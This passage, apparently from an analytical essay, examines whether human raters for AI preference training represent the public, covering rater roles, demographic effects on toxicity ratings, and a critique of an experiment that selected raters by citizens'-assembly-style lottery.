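Technical decisions also had a large effect. Keeping every rating reduced toxicity about 53% more than training on the majority rating did. Ali and colleagues consider such choices more influential than the raters' demographics. The two effects are hard to compare, since the 53% is a relative change and the demographic effects are in percentage points. Still, a developer could recruit a balanced group and then lose much of its diversity by counting only majority ratings.

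People within each group also disagreed a great deal. Their agreement about toxicity ranged from 0.33 to 0.44 across the groups, on a scale where 0 is no more than chance and 1 is perfect agreement. A quota that includes only a handful of people from a group, such as a few women, therefore does little to represent that group.

### Raters who follow instructions

A more basic objection is that raters are doing a job, not voting. They often have written rules, and a company may want them to apply those rules instead of expressing their own preferences. Raters in that position resemble building inspectors, who aren't expected to be a cross-section of the city whose code they enforce.

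Coyne distinguishes three roles for raters. They can extend the designers' judgment to cases the designers have no time to consider, supply evidence about facts or about what the public thinks, or have authority, as representatives of the public, to decide how the model should behave. The wording of a question can suggest one of these roles. "Which best fits company policy?" suggests that raters are extending the company's judgment, whereas "Do you think that most people would find this offensive?" suggests that they are supplying evidence about other people.

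Whether raters need to be representative depends on their role. Raters who extend the designers' judgment do not need to resemble the public, and Coyne calls concern about their demographics misplaced. When ratings are used as evidence of public opinion, the usual method is to use a representative group. When they are used as evidence about what causes harm, it is more important to include people with many different experiences, even in the wrong proportions. The most demanding role is authority, which Coyne argues raters could have only if they were a random or representative selection of the population and the company had agreed to accept their decisions.

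InstructGPT's raters mostly applied the instructions of OpenAI's researchers, who wrote that "we are aligning to our preferences, as the researchers designing this study". The project did not aim to represent the public, so having 75% of its raters under 35 was not a failure to do so. Questions about whose values the model followed should go to the researchers, because they wrote the instructions and chose the raters.

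The objection is weaker when instructions leave room for judgment, as they often do. Coyne points out that InstructGPT's raters also had to judge whether outputs were "helpful, truthful, and harmless", a standard that does not specify whether to apply company policy, public opinion or their own views. Ali and colleagues gave all participants the same written definitions of toxicity and the other qualities, but the groups' ratings still differed.

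The objection also does not help a company that says its model reflects "human values" or "human preferences". If the company hired raters for agreeing with its staff, that description makes its own decisions look publicly supported. Coyne warns that this can seem to shift responsibility for a harmful output from the designers to the raters, although the designers kept control.

### Selecting raters as a citizens' assembly selects members

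Sana and colleagues tested whether a more representative group of raters would produce a better model. Their method, Democratic Preference Optimization, treats existing raters as if they had volunteered for a citizens' assembly. The researchers used leximin, the lottery developed for such assemblies, to draw a panel of 145 from 1,394 PRISM raters.

Quotas for ethnicity, religion, marital status, education, employment, gender and age matched the panel to US adults. The largest panel that could meet all the quotas, within the margins the researchers allowed, had 145 people. In the categories with quotas, the panel's shares were within 4.4 percentage points of their targets.

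Training on the panel alone discards nine-tenths of the data. The researchers therefore also tried a weighted alternative, which keeps everybody's comparisons and gives each one the weight

weight = rater's chance of selection for the panel / number of comparisons from that rater

Suppose one rater has a 10% chance of selection and supplied 50 comparisons, while another, from a scarcer group, has a 40% chance and supplied 20. Each of the first rater's comparisons gets a weight of 0.002, for a total of 0.1. Each of the second's gets 0.02, for a total of 0.4. The second rater has four times as much influence despite supplying fewer comparisons.

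The researchers trained copies of Llama 3.1 8B, a fairly small open model from Meta, on different sets of comparisons, then tested them against 75 principles from Anthropic's Polis exercise with about 1,000 Americans. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 wrote 40 questions for each principle, 3,000 in all, and ranked the models' answers to each question five times. The last column of the table shows how many of the other four models each one beat on average.

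| Training data | Raters | Comparisons | Models beaten (out of 4) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Panel drawn by leximin | 145 | 5,737 | 2.46 |
| PRISM's subset balanced to match the US | 230 | 9,541 | 2.12 |
| Full pool, weighted | 1,394 | 57,750 | 2.01 |
| Full pool, unweighted | 1,394 | 57,750 | 1.93 |
| No preference training | None | None | 1.49 |

In direct comparisons, the panel-trained model beat the one trained on the unweighted full pool 61.8% of the time, where 50% would mean no difference. The weighted model beat the full-pool model only 52.0% of the time. The panel-trained model beat the one trained on PRISM's US subset 57.6% of the time. The order was the same in repeat experiments with two smaller Llama models.

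Sana and colleagues conclude that representative selection brings a model closer to the values of a representative public. The results are encouraging, but several features of the experiment make it uncertain whether representative selection explains them.

The researchers prove that training on a panel has the same objective as training with the weights, when averaged over every panel the lottery could draw. So if demographic balance explained the panel's success, the weighted model should have done about as well. It scored 2 points above an even contest, while the model trained on the panel scored almost 12 above. The researchers drew only one panel, so those 145 people may have been a lucky draw. The published margin of error, about 1.6 points either way, does not account for that possibility.

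The amount of data is another possible explanation. Every model received the same number of training steps, so training went through the full pool's comparisons twice and the panel's about 20 times. The models trained on the two smallest datasets came first and second. The researchers retrained both with fewer steps, so that training changed them about as much as it had changed the full-pool models, and their order did not change. This makes the explanation less likely, but training still went through the panel's comparisons about 12 times.

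The panel was also less American than its quotas suggest. Only 56 of its 145 members were in PRISM's US sample, and 27 were in the British one. A Briton of the right age, religion and education could fill a place meant for an American. If representing Americans made the difference, it is odd that this group produced a better match to Americans' principles than 230 raters selected to represent the United States.

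The small gain from weighting might have come from demographic balance, from giving raters more equal influence, or from both. The panel and the weighted version both stopped heavy contributors from counting for more, while the unweighted full-pool model did not.

GPT-5.2 ranked the answers, with no human judges. Its five rankings for each question agreed well with one another, which shows that it was consistent but not that Americans would have ranked the answers the same way. Longer answers won 53.7% of comparisons, too small a preference to explain the main result.

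Several more runs would answer most of these doubts. The researchers could draw ten panels by leximin and ten groups of 145 at random, weight every rater equally, and ask Americans to compare the resulting models. If the leximin panels consistently did better, demographic balance would be the likely reason. For now, the evidence that a developer can apply an assembly's selection method to preference data is stronger than the evidence that doing so improves a model.

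### A verdict on each premise

Unlike models with a well-defined group of users, general-purpose models have no agreed target population, mainly because companies have not named one, although they could.

The share of people who take part in AI feedback is certainly smaller than the share who take part in civic decisions, but this is almost no evidence that AI feedback is less representative. A pool of 1,500 well-chosen raters could be more representative than 100,000 self-selected voters.

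The demographics of people who give AI feedback are less well documented than those of participants in citizens' assemblies and the best-documented budget votes, such as New York's, but at least as well documented as those of participants in many Polis conversations.

Judging by what they have published, AI companies do less than assembly organisers to correct for skew in who takes part, although some may use quotas without announcing it. Companies and the organisers of budget votes are closer to even. Companies have the least excuse for not correcting skew, because they choose and pay their raters.

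Some people contribute much more AI feedback than others. This is a disadvantage compared with a vote in which everyone has one ballot, but not compared with Polis, and developers can correct for it with a simple weight. Skewed feedback on any widely used model can also affect far more people than an equally skewed budget vote, which is a reason to care more about AI feedback even where it is no more skewed.
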